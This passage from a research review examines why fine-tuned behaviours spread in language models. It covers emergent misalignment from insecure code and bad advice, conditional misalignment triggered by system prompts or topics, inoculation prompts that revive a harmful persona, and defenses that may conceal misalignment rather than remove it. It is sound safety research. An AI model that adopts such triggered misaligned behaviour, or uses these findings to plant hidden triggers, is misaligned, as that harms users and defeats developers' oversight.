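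In the two-feature example, the tangent space is the line through (1, 1). If the test inputs are all mortgage questions, then γ² = 0.5. The requested change is 1 and σ² = 2, so the square of the bracketed expression is 0.25. The output on mortgage questions rises by 0.5, so the spillover is ½ × 0.5² = 0.125. The bound therefore holds exactly, with *c* = ½.

The proof is short for a linear model:

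1. Each step of gradient descent is a weighted sum of the rows of J(S), so the total weight change stays in the tangent space.
2. Closing the gaps *r* requires a total change of length at least |r|/σ.
3. By the definition of overlap, a change of that length in the tangent space alters the test outputs by an average squared amount of at least (γ|r|/σ)².

In a non-linear model, the gradients change as the weights move, so part of the weight change leaves the original tangent space, and the outputs no longer change in exact proportion to the weight change. Awasthi and colleagues show that both errors shrink with the square of |r|, while the main effect shrinks only in proportion to |r|. If the requested change is small enough, the errors can't cancel the spillover.

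### Tests on small models

The researchers tested the theorem on artificial data. Each input was a sequence of five vectors of 80 numbers. Inputs of type A lay near one six-dimensional subspace and inputs of type B near another, and the two subspaces had from zero to six basis directions in common. The researchers pretrained models on 5,000 inputs of both types, shifted the desired outputs for 32 inputs of type A, and fine-tuned the models on only those 32.

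In a linear model, the average squared change on type B was 0.0026 when the subspaces shared no directions and 0.1555 when they shared all six. In a small non-linear model with one attention layer, the figures were 0.0062 and 0.1493. The measured tangent-space overlap rose with the number of shared directions, as the theorem requires. Overlap explains the spillover well, at least in this controlled setting.

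### Why staying close to the original weights doesn't help

The theorem already assumes that the weights move very little from their starting point, so keeping them near it would not solve the problem. The proof relies on small movement to keep the weight change inside the tangent space.

In the two-feature example, a penalty on movement shrinks the effect on both questions, but the mortgage answer still moves half as much as the medical one. Suppose training minimizes the squared error on the medical question plus λ times the squared length of the weight change. The solution is (*a*, *a*), where *a* = 1/(2 + λ). With λ = 2, the output rises by 0.5 on the medical question and 0.25 on the mortgage question, half as much as without the penalty. The penalty can't lead to the narrow solution (0, 1), which is farther from the starting point.

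Similarly, when Awasthi and colleagues penalized distance from the pretrained weights in the attention model, the weights moved much less, but large overlap still produced large spillover. In experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues, weight decay and LoRA also made little difference to how unsafe advice spread across subjects.

Penalizing any change in the model's *output* on the mortgage question would instead push the solution toward (0, 1). The KL penalty of Zhao and colleagues works this way, which may be why it confined behaviors to their training prompts while limits on the weights had little effect.

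### Distance between inputs and distance between activations

Awasthi and colleagues also conclude that distance between inputs does not predict spillover. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that prompts closer to the training data in activation space become more harmful.

One of the experiments behind the conclusion is weak evidence for it. The researchers gave type A and type B inputs the same average but made the type B inputs more spread out, which put them farther from the fine-tuning examples. Spillover grew with distance. But the distant inputs were also larger, and in a linear model, tripling an input's size triples the change in its output and multiplies the spillover by nine. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of distance from that of size.

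The subspace experiment is better evidence that straight-line distance between raw inputs does not capture what affects spillover here. Both types of input were centered on zero, so the average squared distance between them was the same however many directions they shared. But spillover in the linear model rose about 60-fold as they shared more directions.

Li and colleagues measured something else, the cosine distance between activations, which ignores size. Activations also reflect what the model has learned about an input, and they are one ingredient of the gradient. For a single weight matrix, the gradient combines the activation *h* that enters the matrix with a backward signal *b*, which measures how the final output depends on what leaves it. As *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) sets out, the product of two gradients then splits into two factors:

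g(x) · g(x′) = (h · h′) × (b · b′)

For a weight matrix in a language model, the overlap between two examples' gradients is a sum over pairs of tokens. Each term multiplies the similarity of the activations by the similarity of the backward signals. Similar activations therefore favor spillover unless the backward signals disagree, so activation distance can predict spillover even where distance between raw inputs does not. Its predictions should sometimes be wrong, because it ignores the backward signals, which depend on the reply as well as the prompt.

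The second factor may matter less in practice than the formula suggests. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) starts from a gradient-based score for how much each training example contributes to a trait such as "evil", then simplifies it until it needs only activations, replacing the term that links the training input to the test input with a constant. On datasets that were half harmful and half benign, the simplified scores often identified the harmful examples about as well as standard gradient methods did, and were up to 20 times faster. But separating harmful from benign examples is easier than predicting how far a behavior will spread.

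### Limits of the theorem

The theorem covers squared loss, but language models are trained with the logarithmic loss described earlier. It also assumes plain gradient descent, while the experiments used Adam, a common variant that rescales the step for each weight. Adam's weight change need not be a weighted sum of the gradients, so the first step of the proof no longer holds exactly.

The bound also weakens as the dataset grows, which is a larger problem. The overlap γ is a minimum over all directions in the tangent space, and more examples add more directions. In the two-feature example, adding a mortgage question to the training data extends the tangent space to the whole plane, including the direction (0, 1), which doesn't affect mortgage questions. Then γ = 0 and the theorem guarantees nothing. With 6,000 examples of insecure code, a single harmless direction would make the bound zero,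 even if training moved the weights mainly along other directions. A low γ therefore doesn't show that a behavior will stay local.

The assumption of small movement is also uncertain for language models. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, studied 14 language tasks and found that fine-tuning often behaved as the linear approximation predicts when they presented the task as filling in a missing word. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites earlier work that found the relative influence of one input on another stays roughly stable during language model fine-tuning.

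But the approximation doesn't always hold. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) compared LoRA versions of RoBERTa with their linear approximations. On a sentiment task, the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions was 0.54 with no penalty on movement and 0.32 with the strongest penalty. Such a penalty brings fine-tuning closer to the conditions of the spillover theorem. RoBERTa has only 125 million parameters, so this is weak evidence about a model with 32 billion.

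Spillover can also occur when gradients do not overlap at first. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) consider training whose first steps are perpendicular to the weight directions that matter for safety. As the weights move, the gradient can turn toward those directions, so measuring gradients before training would not predict this spillover. Under their assumptions, movement along the sensitive directions then grows at least as fast as the square of training time, and the damage grows with the square of that movement. Doubling a short training run would therefore multiply the minimum damage by 16.

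### Gradient overlap in language models

Awasthi and colleagues propose overlap as an explanation for emergent misalignment, but acknowledge that it needs testing in language models. If the explanation is right, the gradients of insecure-code examples might resemble those of harmful answers even before fine-tuning. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, compared the insecure-code examples of Betley and colleagues with the secure-code controls. They scored each example by how closely its gradient matched the gradients of harmful answers from a misaligned model, then calculated how often a random insecure example outscored a random secure one:

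| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 55.2% | 60.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 43.1% | 86.5% |

Chance is 50%, so the original models showed little or no sign of the expected overlap. The overlap may have developed during training, in which case the linear picture fails here. Reddy and colleagues could also have missed it, since they used compressed gradients from only the last four blocks of layers. The high figure for Mistral is hard to interpret too, because the fine-tuned model had already learned the insecure examples but not the secure ones, and that alone could make the gradients of the two sets differ.

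Gradients taken before training were more useful for the broader question of which ordinary examples weaken a model's safety. Reddy and colleagues used a small Qwen model to find the 20% of Tülu 3's training examples whose gradients best matched those of unsafe replies. They removed these examples and trained three other small models on the rest. This lowered the success rate of an attack that adds an optimized string of characters to harmful requests from 47.7% to 37% in Qwen, from 38% to 30% in Llama, and from 48% to 41% in Olmo. Removing the 20% that a language-model judge rated least safe had almost no effect. In Llama, however, removing the 40% of examples with the best-matching gradients brought the rate back up to 39%.

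Some harmful examples contribute more to the spread than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on bad career advice, which made 45% of its answers misaligned. They used gradients from the fine-tuned model to rank the training examples by influence. Removing a random 20% of the examples and retraining changed the rate little. Retraining without the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and retraining without the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%.

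The rankings differed between models, and for career and educational advice the correlations were sometimes negative. Overlap seems to depend on the model as well as the data, as the theory implies, since a gradient depends on the model's weights. Part of the effect may come from how well the models learned the task. Models trained only on the least influential 20% of the data also gave bad in-domain advice less often, just under 80% of the time compared with about 95%.

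In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report evidence against gradients as the main explanation for lost safety. They fine-tuned safety-trained models on small sets of benign examples, chosen either at random or because their gradients conflicted most or least with safety. All three kinds of set damaged safety to a similar degree. In some models, 100 benign examples raised the rate of unsafe answers from near zero to up to 85.7%. They attribute the damage to the last layers, where the signal to refuse was still present but a stronger signal to comply had overtaken it.

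This result rules out the idea that a few unusual examples cause all the damage. It is weaker evidence against the overlap theory, because a ranking shows only which examples overlap more than others. Nearly all benign examples show an assistant complying with a request, so even the lowest-ranked ones may overlap enough with refusal to weaken it.

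## The complexity of the behavior

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice to anyone who asks for advice, or only to people who ask medical questions. The second rule is the first plus a test of whether the question is medical. This test acts as a gate, which allows the behavior on some inputs and blocks it on others. According to the simplicity account, models learn the simplest rule that fits the training data. On this account, a behavior spreads because the model can fit the training data without a gate.

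One way to make this precise is to count bits. A standard method for choosing between rules is to minimize:

total length = bits to state the rule + bits to state the training replies, given the rule

If every training question is medical, both rules predict the replies equally well, so their second terms are equal, but the gated rule has a longer first term. If the gate takes 10 bits, the rule without it is favored by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. This is equivalent to the Bayesian explanation of the bird-name result, because a rule of length *L* has a prior probability of 2⁻ᴸ.

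The length of a rule depends on the concepts available for stating it. "Give harmful advice" is a short rule for a model that already represents harmfulness, but a model without that concept would need a long list of cases. Even a model that has a concept may not prefer to use it. *Learning Which Features Matter* distinguishes between being able to extract a feature and preferring to use it. RoBERTa learned to represent useful linguistic features early in pretraining, but needed far more text before it preferred them to surface features. What is simple for a model therefore depends partly on its pretraining.

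### Training a narrowly misaligned model

The most direct test of the account comes from Soligo, Turner and colleagues in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (ICLR 2026). To compare the broad rule with the narrow one inside the same model, they needed a model that gave bad medical advice but was otherwise normal.

Ordinary fine-tuning did not produce a model that was misaligned only on medical questions. After training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. Adding good advice on other subjects didn't separate the two behaviors. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad. Training on twelve parts good advice to one part bad removed the general misalignment, but the model then gave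 bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

The researchers therefore penalized changes on other subjects directly:

1. GPT-4o rewrote each medical example as a closely parallel one in another field, such as finance, with a correct and an incorrect answer.
2. The training program lowered the usual loss on the bad medical replies.
3. At the same time, it applied a KL penalty on the rewritten examples, with the original model as the reference.

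loss = loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence from the original model on other subjects

With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. The model could therefore learn the narrow rule, and that rule was as strong in-domain as the broad one. Ordinary training must favor the broad rule for some other reason.

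Some models trained with smaller values of λ also gave no misaligned answers at first, but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the weight changes from fine-tuning. These models had learned the general behavior too weakly for it to show. The researchers therefore compared only models that also passed this scaling test.

They found that training repeatedly on very few examples (about 4 for a rank-1 LoRA, or 15 to 25 for rank 32) also produced narrow misalignment. But these models gave bad medical advice much less often, and in some cases all their misaligned replies were in Mandarin.

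### Efficiency and stability

Soligo and colleagues compared narrow and general solutions in three forms: a steering vector, a rank-1 LoRA and a rank-32 LoRA. All three changed only layer 24 of the model's 48.

They call a solution *efficient* if it reaches a low loss with a small parameter norm, which is the overall size of the change to the model. To measure this, they multiplied each trained solution by a range of factors and recorded the loss on the medical training data each time. The narrow solutions usually needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the lowest loss of the general solutions. In the two-feature example, the narrow change was also larger, but it fitted the data perfectly.

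A solution is *stable* if small disturbances do little damage. The researchers replaced each trained vector or matrix *x* with:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

Here *y* is random noise perpendicular to *x*. For example, at ε = 0.6 the result is 0.8*x* + 0.6*y*. If *y* is as long as *x*, the result has the same length as *x* but points about 37 degrees away from it. In all three forms and at every noise level, the training loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one.

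The difference in loss is less surprising than it looks, because the narrow models had to satisfy the penalty as well as fit the medical data. Adding a requirement can't lower the best loss a model can reach on the original task, so if both training runs found their best solutions, the general model would fit the medical data at least as well as the narrow one. The comparison is still useful because it shows that the narrow rule fits the data less well, but it doesn't explain why the unrestricted solution is misaligned on other subjects.

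The best evidence comes from a follow-up experiment in which the researchers removed the penalty and continued training the narrow models on the same medical data. Both the steering vectors and the LoRA models returned to the general solution, although nothing in the data ruled out another narrow solution that fitted it slightly better. If a developer confines a behavior with a penalty, later training on similar data without it could therefore make the behavior general again.

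Conversely, adding the penalty to a model that had already learned the general solution eventually made the model narrow. The researchers don't find this surprising, because the penalty pushes strongly against misalignment on other subjects, while removing it only takes away a restriction.

### How a gate can raise the loss

It is still odd that being misaligned on every subject helps a model imitate bad *medical* advice. Discussing the results, one of the researchers suggested that a gate that occasionally misfires may be the cause. Fine-tuning uses cross-entropy, a negative-logarithm loss that is very high when a model gives the correct token a tiny probability, so a few misfires can outweigh many small gains.

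Suppose that the loss on each example depends on a single token that makes the advice bad. The following numbers are only an illustration:

| Model | Share of medical questions | Probability of the bad token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 100% | 50% | 0.69 |
| Gate opens | 95% | 60% | 0.51 |
| Gate misfires | 5% | 0.1% | 6.91 |

The gated model does better on 95% of the questions, but its average loss is 0.95 × 0.51 + 0.05 × 6.91, or about 0.83, which is worse than 0.69. In this example, a misfire rate of about 3% is enough to cancel the gated model's advantage.

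Training can push a language model toward the general rule even though such models are very good at recognizing medical questions. The training data contain no other subjects, so opening the gate too often does not raise the loss, while opening it too seldom does. Even if the gate rarely fails to open, the loss can push it further open. A model could avoid most failures by opening the gate whenever it is in doubt, but this is already a step toward the general rule.

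The researchers had not tested this idea when they proposed it. A simple test would compare the losses of the narrow and general models on each medical example. If misfires explain the difference, most of the narrow model's extra loss should come from a few examples. If the extra loss is spread evenly, the narrow solution is probably worse at producing bad advice in general.

Another suggestion from the same discussion is that a model may learn a good version of the simpler rule first, because a gated rule works poorly until the gate is accurate.

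### The link to pretraining

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* also reports that, for a given parameter norm, the general misalignment solution changes the model's predictions on pretraining text more than the narrow one does. This may be because pretraining gives the model a concept of misalignment that affects its predictions about many kinds of text. A small change along the direction representing that concept would then have large effects, including on medical advice.

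The fine-tuned models' outputs fit this explanation. The general solution's KL divergence from the original model was about twice the narrow solution's. The penalty was designed to produce this difference on general questions, but the ratio was similar on medical questions, where the penalty did not apply.

The general solution needs a smaller change in the weights than a narrow one but produces a larger change in the outputs, so whether it counts as the smaller change depends on which we measure. We can't use the rule "models make the smallest change that fits" to predict generalization until we specify the kind of change.

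Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that a concept's influence on pretraining text is hard to define. They also did no pretraining experiments, so their results don't explain why misalignment would become such an influential concept.

### Penalties on the training data

A KL penalty does not always separate a narrow behavior from a broad one. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, calculated the penalty on the harmful training examples themselves, not on examples from other subjects. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B once on each of four datasets, with and without the penalty:

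| Training data | Misaligned on general questions, without → with penalty | Misaligned in-domain, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% → 0.4% | 51.6% → 25.7% |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3% → 2.2% | 22.7% → 8.7% |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8% → 1.6% | 51.7% → 35.8% |
| Bad security advice | 26.3% → 2.0% | 16.8% → 6.6% |

The penalty cut general misalignment by at least 90% but also cut the in-domain behavior by 31% to 62%. Some in-domain loss was to be expected because the penalty opposed the effect of the training data. General misalignment may have fallen more because the general solution moves outputs further from the original model's, even on in-domain questions. Alternatively, the penalty may have weakened the training as a whole, with the broad behavior disappearing first.

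The same penalty also kept models from learning a task that is easy to describe. Kaczér and colleagues trained models to simplify arithmetic expressions in which the operators had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. The models solved 30% to 38% of these problems after ordinary fine-tuning, but at most 1% after fine-tuning with the penalty. Yet the model could still learn to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, scoring 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. Swapping two operators is a short rule, but it contradicts nearly everything the model has learned about arithmetic. So a KL penalty limits departures from the original model's outputs, however simple the new rule is.

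Narrow misalignment may also be easier to reach than the title of Soligo and colleagues' paper suggests. Kaczér and colleagues found that adding 5% carefully selected safe examples to the training data, a method discussed in the next section, nearly removed general misalignment while leaving the in-domain behavior intact. Scaling up the weight changes in these models would show whether they had learned a narrow rule or a weak version of the general one.

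Gates based on a system prompt seem especially easy to learn. When Zhao and colleagues used a KL penalty to confine goblin mentions to a training prompt, the habit became slightly stronger under that prompt. Mixing the goblin data with the original model's own replies without a system prompt worked about as well. With this mix, Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 62.7% of replies under the training prompt and 4.0% under others. A fixed string of words is presumably easier to detect reliably than a subject such as medicine, so a gate that depends on it would seldom turn the behavior on or off at the wrong time.

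### Evidence against a simple preference for small changes

If models generalize broadly because the broad solution needs a smaller weight change, then stronger weight decay, which favors small weights, should make behaviors spread further at the same in-domain rate. Mukherjee and colleagues varied weight decay and found little effect on how unsafe advice spread. This counts against the idea that the size of the weight change matters most, but it doesn't refute the simplicity account, since training may already favor the general solution at every setting tested.

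Their finding that training only the last layers made unsafe advice spread less suggests a better test. Soligo and colleagues measured efficiency at a single layer in the middle of the model. Repeating the measurements at several depths would show whether the general solution's advantage shrinks in the last layers, as it should if efficiency explains breadth.

Zhang and colleagues found no learning schedule that left a model clearly better aligned at a similar training loss. We would expect this result if ordinary training strongly favors the general solution, but they acknowledge that their schedules may never have reached a meaningfully different solution.

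The general solution may not be a single rule either. Li and colleagues extracted misalignment directions for medical advice and insecure code and found them almost perpendicular, so the two datasets can't both have worked mainly by strengthening the same direction. Their models also became less harmful the further they got from the training data, which wouldn't happen if they had learned to be harmful unconditionally. Most fine-tuned models seem to lie somewhere on a range between general and narrow.

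### Mode-hopping

If simplicity depends on a model's existing concepts, the same dataset should have different effects on models with different concepts. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* that this can happen between checkpoints, which are versions of one model saved at different points in pretraining. They studied OLMo3 and Apertus, two families of open models with many published checkpoints.

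Researchers designed prompts in which a shallow pattern and the real task give different answers. In one, the model sees several correctly solved arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a new problem such as 68 − 60. After three solved problems, continuing the pattern gives 4, while doing the arithmetic gives 8. OLMo3-32B scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The researchers call these sudden changes *mode-hopping*.

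Another test placed 90 harmless facts about Hitler in the prompt. From 2 trillion training tokens onward, OLMo3-32B correctly named Hitler about 90% of the time. But its accuracy on questions that required it to both identify him and recall something else about him, such as his doctor's name, varied between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next.

The researchers then fine-tuned checkpoints on insecure code and measured the change in the probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The same data raised this probability for some checkpoints and slightly lowered it for others. The researchers suggest that the representations connecting insecure code with broader misbehavior may break down and recover during pretraining.

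Wen and colleagues attribute mode-hopping to limited capacity. A model learns shallow patterns early in pretraining, and the circuits for these patterns then compete with more general ones for space in the network. The data in each stretch of pretraining may determine which circuits win.

Several checks suggest that the hopping is real:

- Accuracy on ten ordinary benchmarks stayed steady across the same checkpoints.
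- The hops also appeared in the probabilities of the answers, so they don't come from scoring answers as simply right or wrong.
- A single further training step barely changed the results, even at a high learning rate.
- Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the hopping but did not remove it.

The evidence for the capacity explanation is more indirect. Larger models reached the general solution more often, as the explanation predicts, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers compared models at equal training compute. A small experiment supports the part of the explanation that concerns data. When the researchers continued training a checkpoint on pretraining text selected because it had earlier strengthened either pattern-matching or arithmetic, performance on the sums settled in the intended direction. Neither result directly measures competition between circuits.

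The result for insecure code also needs some caution. The steadiness checks used prompts rather than fine-tuned models, and insecure code has only weak effects in many open models. If the true effect is close to zero, differences between training runs could change its sign. Averaging over four runs reduces this problem but may not remove it.

Other fine-tuning results support the same conclusion, however. Wen and colleagues used their prompts to choose two OLMo3-32B checkpoints, one that tended to generalize well and one that didn't. After the same training in mathematics, the first scored 36.3% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and the second scored 29.8%. After general post-training, the first scored 53% and the second 21% on resisting attacks that supply the opening words of a harmful reply. The better checkpoint was the earlier one, so more pretraining does not always improve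 how a model generalizes.

### Was the simplicity account falsified?

In a blog version of the work from May 2026, Wen and colleagues say that they falsified the belief that "simpler solutions generalize better". They tested five measures of how complex a model's solution is. One is the effective rank of the activations (or gradients) on the test examples:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Each *p*ᵢ is the share of the total variation that lies along one direction. The effective rank is 10 if the variation is spread equally over 10 directions, and 1 if it all lies along one. A lower rank suggests a simpler solution. The other measures describe how spread out the activations or gradients are, how large the gradients are, or how similar they are between examples.

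The researchers correlated each measure with the probability of correct answers across checkpoints, using 14 datasets. They did this at every layer and kept the strongest positive and negative correlations. In the blog version, the averages ranged from 0.45 to 0.54. But choosing the best of many layers inflates the correlation for any measure, and even random numbers reached 0.4.

The measures were also inconsistent. On one dataset, the effective rank of the activations correlated with generalization at +0.73 in one layer and −0.59 in another. Checkpoints that generalized well could have a high or a low rank at the same layer.

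The September paper keeps this test but drops the claim of falsification. It moves the results from the main text to an appendix, gives a slightly wider range of 0.35 to 0.56, and concludes that good solutions can be simple or complex, so no single measure of complexity captures generalization. This milder conclusion fits the evidence better, because correlations so close to the random baseline show only that these measures are poor predictors. A better measure of complexity might predict well.

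The test also addresses a different claim from the simplicity account of fine-tuning. It addresses whether simpler solutions work better on new problems, while the simplicity account is about which solutions training tends to find. Both could be true, or only one. In the test with sums, "add one to the last answer" is arguably simpler than arithmetic, so a model that tended to learn simple rules would do badly. The results therefore don't show whether a gated rule is harder to learn than an ungated one.

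### Measuring complexity before training

The account explains nothing if researchers call a rule simple only because a model has learned it. Efficiency and stability avoid this problem because researchers measure them separately from the model's behavior. But they can measure them only after training both a narrow and a general model, and by then they already know how far the behavior spreads. Soligo and colleagues did not test whether their measures could predict the outcome for a new dataset, and experts in a survey had failed to predict emergent misalignment.

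In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) measured the complexity of individual features before fine-tuning. They trained simple classifiers to detect a feature from the model's representations, then calculated the number of bits needed to transmit the correct labels with the classifier's help. Fewer bits mean the feature is easier to extract.

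Researchers used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue film reviews positively when a target feature was present and negatively otherwise. In one task, the target was a rating above 6 out of 10 at the start of the prompt, and the distracting feature was the word "review". When the two features always occurred together in training, the models relied more on the target in tasks where the target was easier to extract than the distracting feature.

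When the target was harder to extract, the models needed more examples in which the distraction appeared alone. In three tasks with increasingly difficult targets, such examples had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the data before the models reliably stopped following the distraction. Cruz and colleagues considered only one pair of features at a time and excluded runs in which training failed to produce a good policy.

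This method doesn't apply directly to emergent misalignment. GPT-2 had to use at least one of the two features, because the correct response varied between prompts. In a dataset of bad medical advice, every target response is bad advice, so the model doesn't need to detect anything. The medical topic is surely easy to extract, yet models trained on such data give bad advice on other subjects. Extractability can help predict which of two cues a model will follow, but not whether it will learn a gate when the data don't require one.

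Forecasting would require comparing the whole gated rule with the ungated one before training. Part of this may be possible, since Nadaf found persona directions in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. Researchers could test how much a small step along such a direction lowers the loss on a new dataset, and how much it changes predictions on ordinary text. They would still need an estimate for the narrow rule, and so far getting one has required training a model to follow that rule. Because of mode-hopping, the measurements would also have to come from the exact checkpoint that the developer plans to fine-tune.

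## Diversity and mixture of the training data

Adding diverse data can make a behavior spread or keep it local, depending on what the new examples contain. A researcher could expand the earlier dataset of bad medical advice with bad advice on other subjects, such as cars and mortgages, or vary only the surface form by rewording or translating the medical questions. The researcher could also add good advice about mortgages, to contrast the harmful examples with ones that lack the behavior.

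Adding different examples to a dataset of bad medical advice eliminates different rules the model could learn. Bad advice about cars doesn't fit "give bad medical advice", and a bad medical answer in French doesn't fit a rule about short English questions. Both still fit broader rules, so they should help the behavior spread. Good mortgage advice fits the medical rule but not "give bad advice", so it should teach the model to give bad advice only about medicine.

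The Bayesian formula used for the bird names shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the broad rule predicts bad advice on 90% of mortgage questions, while the medical rule predicts good advice on nearly all of them. Each good mortgage answer then multiplies the broad rule's relative odds by about 0.1. If those odds began at 1,000 to 1, three good answers would make them even. Real models need far more contrasting examples than this, and in experiments by Soligo and colleagues, good advice on other subjects did not cleanly confine the bad advice to medical questions.

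Contrast also leaves open which condition the model will learn, since the harmful and harmless examples may differ in both subject and layout.

### Harmful data mixed with harmless data

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) first tested a mixture of recipes in which only the subject distinguished the harmful examples from the normal ones. Recipes contained a poisonous ingredient if the dish included fish, and were normal otherwise. The harmful recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on these mixtures, then asked the models the eight standard misalignment questions and versions that mentioned fish or the sea.

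On the ordinary questions, the models gave no misaligned answers at any of the three proportions. But GPT-4o trained with 20% harmful recipes gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time to one who wanted quick money in the maritime industry. The rate was 1.4% for a question about guests for a seafood dinner, though that figure is based on very few answers. None of these users asked for a recipe. The misalignment had spread beyond cooking, but only to conversations about the sea, so it seems to depend on a concept and not just the word "fish".

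In a second experiment, the harmful and harmless data had almost nothing in common. The researchers mixed the insecure-code dataset with ordinary helpful chat, then tested the models with and without a system prompt that told them to fill in a template and answer as a Python string:

| Insecure code in the mix | GPT-4o, no system prompt | GPT-4o, Python string | GPT-4.1, no system prompt | GPT-4.1, Python string |
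|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the Python-string prompt, so the prompt alone doesn't cause them. Raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% barely changed GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers under that prompt, so dilution had a large effect on where the misalignment appeared but little on how often it appeared there. Even 5% insecure code led to some misalignment under the Python-string prompt. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern with both insecure code and bad security advice.

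The defense by Kaczér and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, adds 5% selected safe examples to harmful data, favoring replies to which an aligned model assigns high probability and a misaligned one low probability. A broadly harmful rule predicts these replies worst, so each example is strong evidence against that rule, which may be why so few are enough. Dubiński and colleagues point out that this defense is also a form of mixing, which could hide misalignment instead of removing it, but they did not test the defense.

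### Harmless training afterward

Developers can also try to repair a misaligned model by training it further on harmless data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful chat. After 10,000 examples, the misalignment rate was close to zero on the ordinary questions and 0.41% with the Python-string prompt. The misaligned answers behind the 0.41% came from only two of the eight questions.

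This repair worked much better than mixing. The 6,000 examples of insecure code made up about 38% of the model's training examples across the two stages, yet the rate under the Python-string prompt was some 50 times lower than with a 20% mix. One possible reason is that a model trained on a mixture has to keep fitting the insecure code, so it benefits from learning when each behavior applies. The later training in the repair doesn't require the model to keep the old behavior. Checking whether the repaired model still wrote insecure code would help test this explanation.

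The repair may work less well when the harmless data cover only one kind of use. After the chat-based repair by MacDiarmid and colleagues, up to 70% of the misalignment remained in some agentic tests.

### Inoculation prompts

Developers use inoculation prompts during training to request the unwanted behavior or make it acceptable, then remove the prompts, hoping the behavior will disappear too. Dubiński and colleagues trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". They then found misalignment under innocent prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Those prompts did not cause misalignment in the original model or in models trained on secure code.

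They also tried inoculation on the dataset of facts matching Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Every biographical question came with the same unusual formatting instruction, and the model adopted the persona only when that instruction was present. The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". These are the results with the formatting instruction:

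| Training | System prompt in the test | Gives its name as Hitler | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without inoculation | None | 31% | 11% |
| With inoculation | None | At most 1% in seven of ten models | 6% |
| With inoculation | The inoculation prompt | Nearly 100% | 13% |

Inoculation usually suppressed the persona when the inoculation prompt was absent but made the persona much stronger when the prompt was present. Other prompts also brought it back. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies never claimed to be Hitler and others did up to 90% of the time. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could trigger the persona. That instruction shares words with the inoculation prompt but has the opposite meaning, so the trigger depended at least partly on surface wording, although the persona itself affected answers on many subjects.

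A different inoculation prompt asked for answers that a well-known 20th-century person might have given. It worked much better, suppressing the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts restored it. Describing the unwanted behavior more closely in the inoculation prompt may narrow the range of prompts that bring it out, but two prompts are too few to establish this.

These experiments also show that a harmless reason for requesting vulnerable code doesn't always keep misalignment from spreading. Betley and colleagues had found no broad misalignment when users requested the code for teaching, and Dubiński and colleagues reproduced this with the standard questions. But when they wrapped the questions in text about preparing class materials, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with almost never after training on secure code. GPT-4o's rate was only 0.3%.

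### On-policy data and reasoning traces

Training a model on its own replies, known as on-policy data, reduces this problem in some models. Dubiński and colleagues used an inoculation prompt to ask for confident wrong answers to 6,000 trivia questions. After training on its own answers, GPT-4.1 was misaligned 11.6% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 21.6% after training on answers by Qwen3-32B. The GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers also showed no misalignment under two similarly worded prompts, including one that asked for right answers.

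On-policy data helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially but not Qwen3-32B. Across several versions of the data, misalignment was higher when the model had assigned lower probability to the training replies. This may be because training changes the model less when the inoculation prompt already leads it to give similar replies.

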